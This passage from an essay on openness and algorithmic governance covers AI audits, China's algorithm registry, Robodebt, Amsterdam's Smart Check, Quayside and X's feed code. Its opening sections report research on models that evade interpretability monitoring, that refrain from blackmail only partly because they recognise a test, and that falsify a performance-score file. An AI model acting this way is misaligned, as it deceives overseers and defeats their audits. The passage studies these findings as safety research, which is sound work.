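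A more serious problem is that models do many things without using the concepts that the lens detects. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model said French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. It had been trained so much on continuing texts that it apparently no longer needed the concept to do so. The researchers warn that a harmful habit might become automatic in the same way, and they don't claim that using the lens is enough to monitor a model. If a traffic system has sent anxious messages to carers every Sunday for two years, that habit might also have become automatic, and the lens could miss it.

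The lens can also show why a good audit result may be misleading. Researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged situation where it could blackmail an executive who was planning to shut it down. It never tried to in 180 trials, but the lens found words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. It still refrained in the other 167, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test. But a city that published only the first result would have made the system look safer than it was.

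### Aims that nobody planted

Researchers plant the aims in these experiments because they need to know the right answer to calculate how often auditors succeed. Nobody chose the traffic system's strategy, however. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training to plant a habit changes a small part of a model in a recognisable way, which may make the habit easier to find than one that developed gradually across the whole system. Investigators in these experiments also know that there is something to find, while the transport office's auditors would have to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there was.

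The success of the Jacobian lens may depend partly on how researchers planted the aims. They trained one test model on documents about cheating in programming tasks. After this training, but before the model received any rewards for cheating, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent in its internal activity. The model may have learned words for what it later did from the documents. The traffic system, by contrast, might learn to exploit guilt by trial and error without a concept of guilt, just as the invented news feed could make people partisan without a concept of a partisan.

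Audits do sometimes turn up behaviour that nobody planted, but nobody can say what fraction of it they find. Anthropic says that one of its AI investigators noticed several unexpected tendencies in Claude Opus 4 before its release. In a later audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score, and the lens detected "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Auditors could already see the edit in the record of what the model did, and the lens helped them interpret it.

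Some aims may be hard to find because they show up only over time. In *AuditBench*, one planted habit was to become much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the AI investigator mistook it for flattery. Another habit was deferring to users who were wrong. The investigator found it in 17 of 64 investigations using conversation alone, and in 41 using summaries of longer test conversations. But the summaries made the investigator worse at finding some other habits, apparently because it relied on them instead of exploring for itself.

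The traffic system could develop over months as real people change their habits in response to it. Suppose its messages have no noticeable effect in the first week but gradually persuade carers to give up clients across the river. An auditor who tested a copy of the system for two days might read a thousand harmless messages. Simulated residents would help only if they changed as real ones do, which is part of what the auditor is trying to find out. The system may also keep learning after the audit, so a report from January might no longer describe it in June. Auditors would be more likely to detect gradual persuasion if they measured the messages' effects on residents over months.

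### Taking the auditors' word for it

Researchers have found concealed aims that the models' own answers didn't reveal, and their tools are improving, so these studies don't show that hidden optimisation is a permanent barrier. But the progress has mostly helped specialists. A resident of the unexplained city can't search the training data or examine the system's internal activity, and publishing the results in full wouldn't enable her to judge them.

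So if auditors discovered the system's strategy, the unexplained city would become something like the published city for them, but everyone else would have only their report. Whether that is enough depends on why openness is supposed to matter. It wouldn't satisfy the argument from judgement, because a carer who read that the system tends to exploit guilt still wouldn't know whether it was exploiting hers on a particular Sunday. It might satisfy Lazar's publicity requirement, as long as residents could test the auditors' results and had good reason to trust them.

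Auditing games are one way to test the results. The city could make several copies of its system, have one group of engineers plant aims in some of them, and ask another group to examine them all without knowing which had been altered. Residents could then look up how often the auditors had been right, much as a patient can ask how often a medical test misses a disease. This record would still leave some doubt about unplanned aims, but it would be much better than relying on the auditors' own confidence.

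It is harder to give people reasons for trust. Researchers at Anthropic did or contributed to most of the work described here, often on the company's own models. This was useful, and they published many failures and limitations along with their successes. Sheshadri and colleagues also released their 56 models and the investigator, and the lens's developers released its code. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently reproduced some of the findings about the lens on a model with published parameters. Outsiders can therefore check whether the methods work, but they can't use the methods to check a company's private models unless the company or the law gives them access.

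The city would face the same problem. If the director chose and paid the auditors and decided what they could inspect, the auditors would have an incentive to stop looking too soon. The director could also suppress an unfavourable report or hire a more agreeable firm the next year. A council committee could solve part of this problem by appointing the auditors and guaranteeing their right to publish. It would also need to make sure the auditors didn't expect to work for the system's developer afterwards.

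Honest auditors can still disagree, just as Young's two methods gave different figures for how often models acknowledged the professor. If one firm said the traffic system was exploiting carers and another said it was only giving them useful warnings, both might have good evidence. The office could publish both reports, but residents would still need someone with the authority to decide whether the messages should continue in the meantime.

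## Does openness separate legitimate rule from authoritarian control?

A council committee can appoint independent auditors for the traffic system because residents elect the council and can replace it. Under a government that nobody can vote out, the auditors' reports might go only to the officials who ordered the system. Many people think that secrecy distinguishes such governments from others, and that a government that openly explains how it controls people isn't authoritarian. They could mean that authoritarian rulers typically conceal how they rule, that openness would weaken them, or that openness would make their rule legitimate. Someone can consistently accept the first two claims and reject the third.

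### Fuller and Raz on public rules

Legal philosophers had a version of this dispute long before it arose about AI. H. L. A. Hart held that a rule can be valid law however immoral it is. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller disagreed. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) accused Hart of ignoring an internal "morality of order" that all law needs. He later divided it into eight requirements: laws should be general, public, clear, consistent, possible to obey, fairly stable and applied only to future conduct, and officials should enforce them as announced. He thought a system that flagrantly failed any of these wasn't a legal system.

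Fuller called this a morality because a ruler who publishes rules that people can follow, and then keeps to them, treats people as able to plan their lives and take responsibility for what they do. He also thought that tyrants find such rules hard to govern by. In the summer of 1934, for example, the Nazi leadership had dozens of people murdered and then passed a law making the killings legal.

Hart replied that Fuller's principles only make law more effective, and that by the same reasoning poisoning would have an inner morality, since some ways of poisoning people work better than others. In *Positivism and Legality*, Waldron (2008) argues that Hart never gave Fuller a clear answer, because he sometimes suggests that legality has moral significance and elsewhere scorns the idea.

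In "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977), Raz agreed that laws have to be open, clear and stable, because otherwise they couldn't guide anyone. But he compared these qualities to the sharpness of a knife, which can serve bad ends as well as good ones, as Double Aspect's *Lost Virtue* (2018) recounts. He wrote that an undemocratic legal system based on racial segregation and religious persecution might in principle "conform to the requirements of the rule of law" better than the legal systems of enlightened Western democracies. McIlwaine criticises this passage in *Denying Human Rights, Upholding the Rule of Law*.

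Both philosophers would see some value in the transport office's published toll formula. The carer can use it to plan her day and to check that the office charged what it said it would. Fuller would consider this a moral achievement and some evidence that the director isn't a tyrant. He would be much less impressed if the office published code that changed every night, since nobody can follow rules like that. The retimed signals and tailored messages aren't rules for her to follow at all. For Raz, the formula would show only that the office has an effective tool. A director who wanted to keep poor people out of the city centre could do it with a clear, stable, published formula.

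Raz later changed his mind about what the rule of law is good for. In a passage that Double Aspect quotes, he concluded that it makes governments more likely to act with the "manifest intention" of serving the people they govern. A toll designed to exclude the poor would presumably fail this test, even if every driver could follow the formula. The new view makes the rule of law a better guide to legitimacy, but only by adding a requirement about the government's aims, which openness can help residents check but can't itself satisfy.

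Fuller's moral point holds despite the comparison with a knife, because people are better off when they can plan around the rules. His other claim, that tyrants avoid public rules, depends on how real governments behave.

### China's algorithm registry

China's voters can't remove their national leaders, but its government was one of the first to make companies report how their algorithms work. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and cover personalised feeds, rankings, search filters and programs that assign work to people such as delivery riders. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) is an English translation of the rules.

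In China, a company must register an algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching the service, the company must tell the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), what kind of algorithm it uses and where. It must also submit a self-assessment and a text for publication. If the documents are complete, the regulator issues a registration number, which the company must display with a link to the public entry.

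On paper, users of these services get more than residents of the published city. Companies must tell them the algorithm's purposes and main workings, and let them switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels used to target them. If an algorithm has a major influence on someone's interests, the company must give them an explanation, and it must provide an easy way to complain. The transport office in the published city offers the carer nothing like this.

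The public entries contain very little, however. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, looked at the first thirty, which the CAC released in August 2022. Most were a single page long. The social media company Weibo described how it ranks its "hot search" topics roughly like this:

(search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

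Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this. The same rules require companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to prominently display information that fits them on front pages and in hot searches. Nobody could tell from Weibo's formula how this duty affects the list.

The regulator sees more than the public does. Sheehan and Du found in screenshots from the registry's user manual that companies must name each training dataset and its source, and report whether the algorithm uses biometric data. They must also upload a security assessment that the public can't read. They apparently don't have to hand over their code. Officials may not understand everything they receive. At one meeting, ByteDance employees reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain the company's algorithms to the CAC.

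Sheehan and Du consider the European Union's Digital Services Act the closest parallel to the Chinese registry, since it also requires transparency about recommendation algorithms. A European who dislikes how officials use that information can vote against the governments that passed the act. Chinese citizens can't do this. Their government decides what counts as a risk, and it doesn't use the registry to ask them whether an algorithm is biased.

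The system had grown to include 868 generative AI services by the end of April 2026, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, and that month the authorities began a campaign whose targets included products that should have filed and hadn't. Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to getting a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that many AI firms now only have to register, and Matt Sheehan, who thinks regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. If Sheehan is right, the registry also lets the state decide which systems may steer people. On 9 November 2026, a combined filing system for algorithms, generative AI and blockchain services replaced the original registry, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The public can search the new system too.

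Other changes in 2026 gave the state more access without giving the public more. Police have had explicit powers to inspect companies' algorithms since 1 October, and can also check the "orientation" of content when working with other authorities, according to Canal 26's *China endurece de manera estricta los controles sobre datos, contenido digital* (2026). Zhang's *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations* (2026) reports that trade secret regulations that took effect in June explicitly protect data and algorithms for the first time. Trade secrecy isn't unique to authoritarian states, since Northpointe relies on it in the United States.

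The state's interest in algorithms can also help the people those algorithms steer. In January 2026, the CAC issued a list of practices that delivery, ride-hailing and shopping platforms should avoid. By May, major companies had made 63 changes, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms*. Several platforms promised not to assign orders by a rider's age or gender. Platforms also promised not to charge customers more because they were willing to pay more. A traffic system might exploit a carer who can't postpone her visits in the same way. The CAC admitted that some companies had corrected only some of their faults. Riders and customers can complain about a platform, but the rules give them no way to challenge the government's demands about what platforms should promote.

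The registry supports Raz more than Fuller. China's government openly publishes the duty to promote official values, so it evidently can tolerate public rules. But Fuller required clarity as well as publication, and "mainstream value orientations" is so vague that a company can't be sure what will satisfy the regulator. Fuller's claim about tyrants looks more plausible if it concerns rules that would also limit officials. The registry is weaker evidence of how openness affects an authoritarian government, because the government has mainly made companies disclose information to it.

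### What people aren't told about social credit

China's social credit system consists of many separate programmes, including a court blacklist of people who don't make payments judges have ordered, records of whether companies obey regulations, and city schemes with their own rules. There is no single national score that rises and falls with everything a person does, though Western reports often describe one. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, the behaviour that damages a person's record ranges from serious crime to misconduct on the subway, and often includes protesting or spreading unsanctioned information online. In some cities, people with poor records may face restrictions on travel or internet use.

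Parts of this are very public. Courts, for instance, publish the names of people on the blacklist so that others will avoid dealing with them. But this openness is about the people under control, who learn nothing from it about how officials use their power.

Many people in China approve of these social credit programmes. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, found that approval was strongest among older, wealthier, better-educated and urban people, who tended to see social credit as a way to promote honest dealing, not as an invasion of privacy. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested whether people approved partly because they didn't know social credit could be used for repression. Digital surveillance lets a government punish selected people without others noticing, and propaganda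 and censorship can further hide the punishment.

Stanford SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* describes a survey experiment with 750 college students in three regions of China. Telling students that the social credit system could be used for repression significantly reduced their support, by 12%. Telling them that it helped to maintain social order didn't increase support. They may have heard this often already, because most of the 650 state media reports that the researchers analysed emphasised social order, and only 2.8% portrayed the system negatively.

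The experiment is good evidence that concealment can help a government win approval. The students' private support may have fallen further than the survey showed, because they may have been cautious about criticising the government, especially after reading about repression. But college students aren't typical of the population, and a 12% drop would leave most of the support in place. Some people may know about the repressive uses and approve of them. A separate study by Ping Xu, Brian Krueger and Marc Hutchison found that support depends on which behaviour the system monitors and how the media present it, according to the University of Rhode Island's *PSC Professors examine public support for China's social credit system* (2026).

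Xu and colleagues also surveyed 2,028 internet users across the country and found that those who had learned about social credit through state media were more supportive of it. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who already trusted the government may have been more likely to follow its media.

Surveys showing that people accept an authoritarian government's methods measure perceived legitimacy, and some of this approval may depend on people not knowing what the government has hidden from them. If informing people reduces their support, their earlier approval is poor evidence that they endorse how the government treats them. Support that remained after they had learned everything would be better evidence, although they still couldn't withdraw it in an election.

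### Why openness can be dangerous for autocrats

The students in the experiment only had to change their minds, but bringing down an autocrat usually takes many people acting together, and published information can help them coordinate. Suppose 400 carers in the traffic city each lose a tenth of their pay to tolls, and each would join a blockade of the bridge if she expected at least 300 others to come. A carer who knows only about her own losses will probably stay at home. But if the office publishes the number of carers losing this much, each one learns that enough others have the same complaint and that they know it too, so a blockade becomes possible even though no more carers are angry than before.

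The political scientists James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland formalized this argument in *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* (2015). They measured how much economic data governments disclosed and found that in autocracies, more disclosure went with more mass protest and made regimes less stable. Their model also predicts that disclosure makes protests depend more on how well the government is performing, so it is most dangerous to autocrats who are doing badly.

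Governments choose how much to publish, so other differences between countries may explain part of the result. In later work, Hollyer and his colleagues argued that an autocrat may accept the risk of disclosing economic data because the threat of mass unrest discourages rivals inside the regime from trying to replace him. An autocrat can therefore use openness to hold on to power, even if it makes the regime as a whole more vulnerable to protest.

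In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue that dictators increasingly try to convince people that they govern well instead of terrorising them. Better-informed citizens know when this isn't true, so the ruler buys their silence or censors them. He also has to hide this, because people who knew about the censorship would have less reason to believe good news about his rule.

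If this is right, these rulers depend on hiding their methods as well as their failures. This kind of control fails Kant's publicity test, because a ruler couldn't announce "I pay the newspapers to say the economy is growing" and still expect readers to be reassured.

Other autocrats conceal much less. As Kant noticed, rulers with overwhelming power don't need to hide their plans, and a ruler who governs by fear wants people to know about the punishments. Minow (2026), in *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges*, observes that autocracies from ancient Rome to North Korea have not pretended to protect freedom, while authoritarian governments in supposedly constitutional democracies now operate "with the veneer of legitimacy and legality". She adds that totalitarian regimes terrify people partly by giving no comprehensible reasons for arresting them. So even a government that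 advertises its violence may leave people unable to tell whom it will arrest next or why.

Secrecy therefore seems typical of authoritarian governments that depend on looking competent or lawful, but it isn't universal. These governments mainly conceal repression, failures and the manipulation of news. They can publish a great deal else, as China's registry shows.

There is reasonably good evidence that openness about those subjects weakens authoritarian control, at least somewhat. But people mostly need a way to act on what they learn. A regime that can find and arrest protest organisers has less to fear from publishing bread prices. The evidence also concerns economic figures and the repressive uses of surveillance, not descriptions of algorithms. A description of a government's ranking program might help people coordinate if it revealed which protests the program hides, but a formula like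 Weibo's wouldn't.

### Open or secret, removable or irremovable

Openness could weaken authoritarian rulers without making their rule legitimate. We can separate the two questions by comparing cases that differ both in how open the control is and in whether the people under it can remove those responsible.

| | People can remove those in power | People can't remove those in power |
|---|---|---|
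| Open | Stockholm's congestion charge, which the city's voters approved in 2006 | South Africa's pass laws, which restricted where black people could live and work |
| Secret | Britain's codebreaking during the Second World War | Repressive uses of social credit in China |

The pass laws are the hardest case for the view that openness makes control legitimate. The government published them, and black South Africans knew them well because the police could demand to see their passes at any time. Openness had some value even here, since someone who knew the rules could try to avoid arrest. But the people who carried the passes couldn't vote for the parliament that made the laws.

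Fuller could reply that the apartheid government didn't meet his standards. It detained people without trial and used vague security laws against its opponents, which supports his view that oppressive governments find it hard to keep to public rules. But if the government had kept to them perfectly, Black South Africans would have suffered fewer arbitrary arrests, which is important, and would still have had reason to object to being told where to live by a government they had no part in choosing.

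Britain's wartime codebreaking shows that secrecy alone doesn't make control authoritarian. Voters removed Winston Churchill's government in July 1945, although the public didn't learn about the codebreaking until the 1970s. Revealing it during the war would have ruined it, and its target was an enemy army. But voters couldn't decide whether the next government should continue the codebreaking, because they didn't know about it.

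This is a much bigger problem for the secret city. Its residents may be able to vote out the mayor, but they have no reason to ask the new mayor about a traffic system they've never heard of, so it could outlast any number of elections. Secrecy can gradually make a power impossible to remove, even when voters can remove the people who hold it. Openness is therefore important in a democracy, and Lazar is right to include transparency among his five constraints on governing power.

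Still, the legitimacy of control seems to depend mostly on whether the people under it can remove it. The main complaint against South Africa's pass laws would have remained if the government had published even more about them, but would have begun to disappear if black South Africans had gained the vote, and with it the power to repeal the laws. In Stockholm, the referendum did more to change who controlled the charge than another report on traffic flows would have.

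The pass laws count as authoritarian by definition if authoritarian control means rule that people can't authorise, limit or remove. But the people subject to them clearly had a serious complaint, whatever we call the government.

A better objection is that voters can remove a government and still treat a minority badly. If the traffic city elects its mayor, a few thousand carers can't outvote half a million other residents who enjoy the emptier roads. The carers need courts or an appeals panel that can limit what the majority does to them, which is why the definition includes limits as well as removal. Carers who live outside the city and drive in every day may have no vote there, so they may be unable to remove a system that most drivers can.

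In March 1960, black South Africans used their knowledge of the pass laws to organise against them. Thousands of people left their passes at home and gathered at the police station in Sharpeville, inviting arrest. The police opened fire and killed at least 69 of them, and the pass laws lasted until 1986. Everyone involved already knew what the laws required. The protesters lacked a safe way to get rid of the laws, and publicising them more widely would not have provided one.

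## Does disclosure lead to correction?

Unlike the protesters at Sharpeville, people in democracies have elections, courts, regulators and newspapers, so they should find it easier to correct a system once they learn how it works. Those who think openness is enough rely on this. Four public cases suggest when disclosure leads to correction.

| Case | What people could learn | Who could act on it | What changed |
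|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Recipients, reporters and tribunals learned the rule within about two years, but not officials' doubts about whether it was legal | Ministers and the Federal Court | The government dropped the rule in 2019, after a court case |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Anyone could read about the model, and journalists got its code and test results | A city official who answered to the elected council | He stopped it in 2023, after a pilot |
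| Quayside, Toronto | Anyone could read a plan of more than 1,500 pages | A public agency and three governments | The developer cut the plan back in 2019 and withdrew in 2020 |
| X's feed | Programmers could read part of the ranking code | X and, in Europe, the European Commission | The Commission fined X, but not for how it ranks posts |

These cases can't show how often disclosure leads to correction, because the news doesn't cover offices that quietly fix a mistake after one complaint or offices whose mistakes nobody notices.

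### A rule that many people knew about

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office records income for the whole year. To find supposed overpayments, Robodebt divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. A student might earn nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then stop claiming and earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. The scheme would assume she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed, and send her a bill even though she had reported her income truthfully. According to The Conversation, averaging suited people with steady earnings but was especially likely to be wrong about students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

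Robodebt used simple automation rather than machine learning, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says it was not technically an AI system. Anyone at the department could have explained its rule in a sentence, so the difficulty of understanding trained models played no part in how long it lasted.

Secrecy only partly explains why the scheme lasted. Lazar credits a class action with revealing the averaging, but Australian newspapers were already describing it by January 2017. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging and several inquiries by oversight agencies. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and each concerned one person's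 debt. The department could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which publishes its decisions, but it accepted its losses and kept billing other recipients.

Recipients therefore had limited contestability, because they could get a decision changed but not the rule behind it. The appeals panel in the authorised city can order a change in the rule itself. Robodebt's rule changed only after Victoria Legal Aid took individual cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The government conceded that one recipient's debt was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averaging that November. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this, according to The New Daily (2023).

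The one thing the public didn't know was that government lawyers had advised, before the scheme began, that the law probably didn't allow averaging. If the department had published that advice in 2015, recipients might have gone to court years earlier. This is a good argument for openness about legal advice, which few people have in mind when they ask a government to publish its algorithms.

In 2022 the next government set up a Royal Commission, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, which made the advice public. The commission heard 115 witnesses and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). Recipients had settled their class action in 2020, but their lawyers used the new evidence to reopen the case, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.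 Disclosure led to correction here because the recipients already had a way to use what they learned in court.

### What Australia did next

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions, according to Information Age. The government accepted the recommendations fully or in principle.

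Reform has been slow. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that Australia's information regulator reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. In November 2026, the government still hadn't said when it would publish a draft of its promised legal framework, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. A member of parliament had introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and offer a review.

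Meanwhile, the government had introduced another automated tool, for elderly people who need care. Since November 2025, human assessors have collected information about each person, and the tool has used it to determine how much funding the person can get. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked for reassessment because their health had got worse were given a lower level of support, and that assessors couldn't override the result. The department received 834 requests for an internal review. At the time of the report, the Senate had passed a bill to let assessors use their professional judgement, but the lower house hadn't voted on it. An assessor who has just met the person may know that the result is wrong. Publishing the tool's formula would help her explain why, but she still couldn't change the result.

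### Amsterdam's open experiment

Amsterdam's city government did most of what Robodebt's critics could have asked for. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. More than half of the city's investigations had found no wrongdoing, and officials hoped to investigate fewer innocent people. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes the project, which Lighthouse Reports investigated with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

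The designers chose a type of trained model that lets people see how each piece of information affects an applicant's score. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city described the model in a public register, tested it for bias and consulted outside experts. When Lighthouse asked for the code and documents, the city supplied them at once. It couldn't legally share applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on the records itself and sent back the totals.

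The first version of the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team changed how much weight each past case had in training, and most of the gap disappeared. But when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot.

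He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. He acted much as Mill expected people to act when they know they will have to account for what they do. The bias tests gave him a reason to stop, but he also had to answer to a council. In the published city, the director could post equally bad figures and keep the system running.

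The people Smart Check would have screened had much less influence. The city consulted its Participation Council, 15 people who included benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members persuaded the designers to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 they asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the experiment anyway. Members of the elected council only heard about the pilot in the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than consulting them.

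Elected members might have had useful views on what "fair" should mean. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

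The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and to Dutch applicants by the second. The city chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a sensible reason, but Lighthouse points out that when groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating, narrowing one gap can widen another. No published test could have shown that the model was fair by every standard, so someone had to choose a standard, and officials did so without a vote.

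Stopping the model didn't end the unfairness either. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others, according to the city's own analysis. It promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

Amsterdam also never fully updated its public Algorithm Register. The entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness* and last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. But it still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do, and it leaves out the pilot's results. A resident who read only the official disclosure would think that the city had given up a fairer system for no reason.

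### What people can do with an explanation

Different explanations let people do different things. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk compares two common kinds by whom they empower. Counterfactual explanations tell someone what would have to change for her to get a different decision. Transparency, in Pamuk's sense, means disclosing the model's technical details and how much each piece of information contributed to the result.

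A counterfactual is easy to use. The office might tell the carer that she would have paid less if she had crossed the bridge later. Pamuk argues that such advice also gives the office more power over her. The office decides which counterfactual to offer, so it could instead suggest that she stop serving a client across the river. From either suggestion, she learns how to adapt to the rule but not whether the rule is reasonable.

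Pamuk gives the example of "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department uses AI to search foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups, so that it can revoke the students' visas. Suppose the department told a student which phrases had led it to revoke her visa. Other students could protect themselves by avoiding those phrases, but then the government would be controlling what they say more effectively than before.

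Transparency mainly helps experts. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been very open about a program that scores the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county published much of its data, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher observe the staff. Academics have used this information to argue about whether the program is biased, and they still disagree. Pamuk complains that officials have never defended their choices in a forum that could reach the families most affected.

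She wants officials to provide what she calls a system-level justification. They would have to explain in public why they set up the system, what it optimises, and who gains and loses from it. Citizens could then judge these choices by their own political standards. Robodebt shows how the three kinds of explanation differ.

| Explanation | What a recipient might have learned | What she could have done with it |
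|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Her debt would shrink if she sent in her old payslips | Reduce her own debt |
| Transparency | The department divided her yearly income by 26 | Show that the sum was wrong in her case, perhaps with an adviser's help |
| System-level justification | Why officials thought averaging was lawful, and how many people they expected to bill wrongly | Join others in challenging the scheme |

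Pamuk supports her view with a British case from 2020. After the government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, a formula set students' grades using their teachers' rankings and their school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep grades in line with earlier years. Students protested, the government withdrew the formula's grades within days, and two senior officials left their jobs.

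Pamuk thinks the formula met Lazar's standards, because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules and it didn't discriminate illegally. This isn't quite fair to Lazar, who also thinks people should have a chance to influence rules before officials apply them. The students didn't get that chance. But Pamuk is right that they objected to the outcome as well as the procedure, since they thought the formula favoured private schools.

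I doubt the government's justification mattered as much as Pamuk suggests. Hundreds of thousands of students got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. They would probably have protested whatever the government had said. Robodebt's recipients got their letters at different times over several years, and many must have assumed that the mistake was their own. Publishing how many bills were wrong would have shown them otherwise.

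### A published plan and a disputed right to approve it

Robodebt's recipients learned about the rule after it had cost them money, but Toronto residents could read about a system while it was still a proposal. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, wanted to develop Quayside, a 12-acre site on the city's waterfront. It proposed sensors in public places, traffic signals that could give slow walkers more time to cross, and kerbside prices that rose and fell with demand. In June 2019 the company published the details in a plan of more than 1,500 pages.

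The plan was long but hard to use, and an expert panel advising on it found it "frustratingly abstract". But much of the argument was about who had the right to approve it. Sidewalk Labs had been working with Waterfront Toronto, an agency set up by the federal, provincial and city governments. Residents don't elect its board. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association had gone to court that April, arguing that the agency had no power to approve a project with so much surveillance. Sidewalk Labs also proposed a new trust to decide who could collect data in the district, so a private company was designing the body that would regulate it.

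Once the plan was out, Waterfront Toronto's own chairman objected that the agency had not helped to write it and that it was too early to discuss Sidewalk Labs' proposal to extend its methods to about 190 acres. In October 2019, the company agreed to keep to the original 12 acres, drop the trust and leave the regulation of data to governments. The agency could demand these large concessions because the company couldn't build anything without its approval.

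Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, a few weeks before the agency was due to make its final decision. It blamed economic uncertainty, and the pandemic had made property development riskier. Critics may have contributed by making the project slower and less profitable, but nobody can say whether the company would have stayed in a better economy. The concessions of 2019 are better evidence that disclosure had an effect. The company made them before construction began, when changing the plan was still cheap.

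### What X's code leaves out

In March 2023, Twitter, now called X, published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' feeds. A trained model estimates how likely a user is to respond to a post in various ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. At the time, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, the photo's score is

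0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.001 = 0.0635.

The same user has only a 2% chance of liking a provocative political post but a 1% chance of replying to it, so that post's score is

0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.145.

The political post scores much higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. Readers could work out this useful fact from what X published. But X did not publish the trained model's parameters or training data, and without them nobody outside the company could calculate the probabilities or tell which kinds of political post got the most replies. In January 2026, X published code for a newer version. Its developers said they had removed every hand-designed feature and left the model to learn what is relevant from users' behaviour, so the code around the model reveals less about how posts are ranked than it did before.

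The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user, and give researchers access to data. They must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create for society. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act. The Commission found that X's blue check marks misled users, that its database of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

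Two of these three breaches were failures of openness, and none concerned how X ranks posts. The Commission has been investigating the ranking system separately, and in January 2026 it extended that investigation to cover X's move to the newer system. The act lets the Commission demand information and punish a company for withholding it, but the Commission has not yet ruled on what the feed does to its users.

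### An experiment on the feed itself

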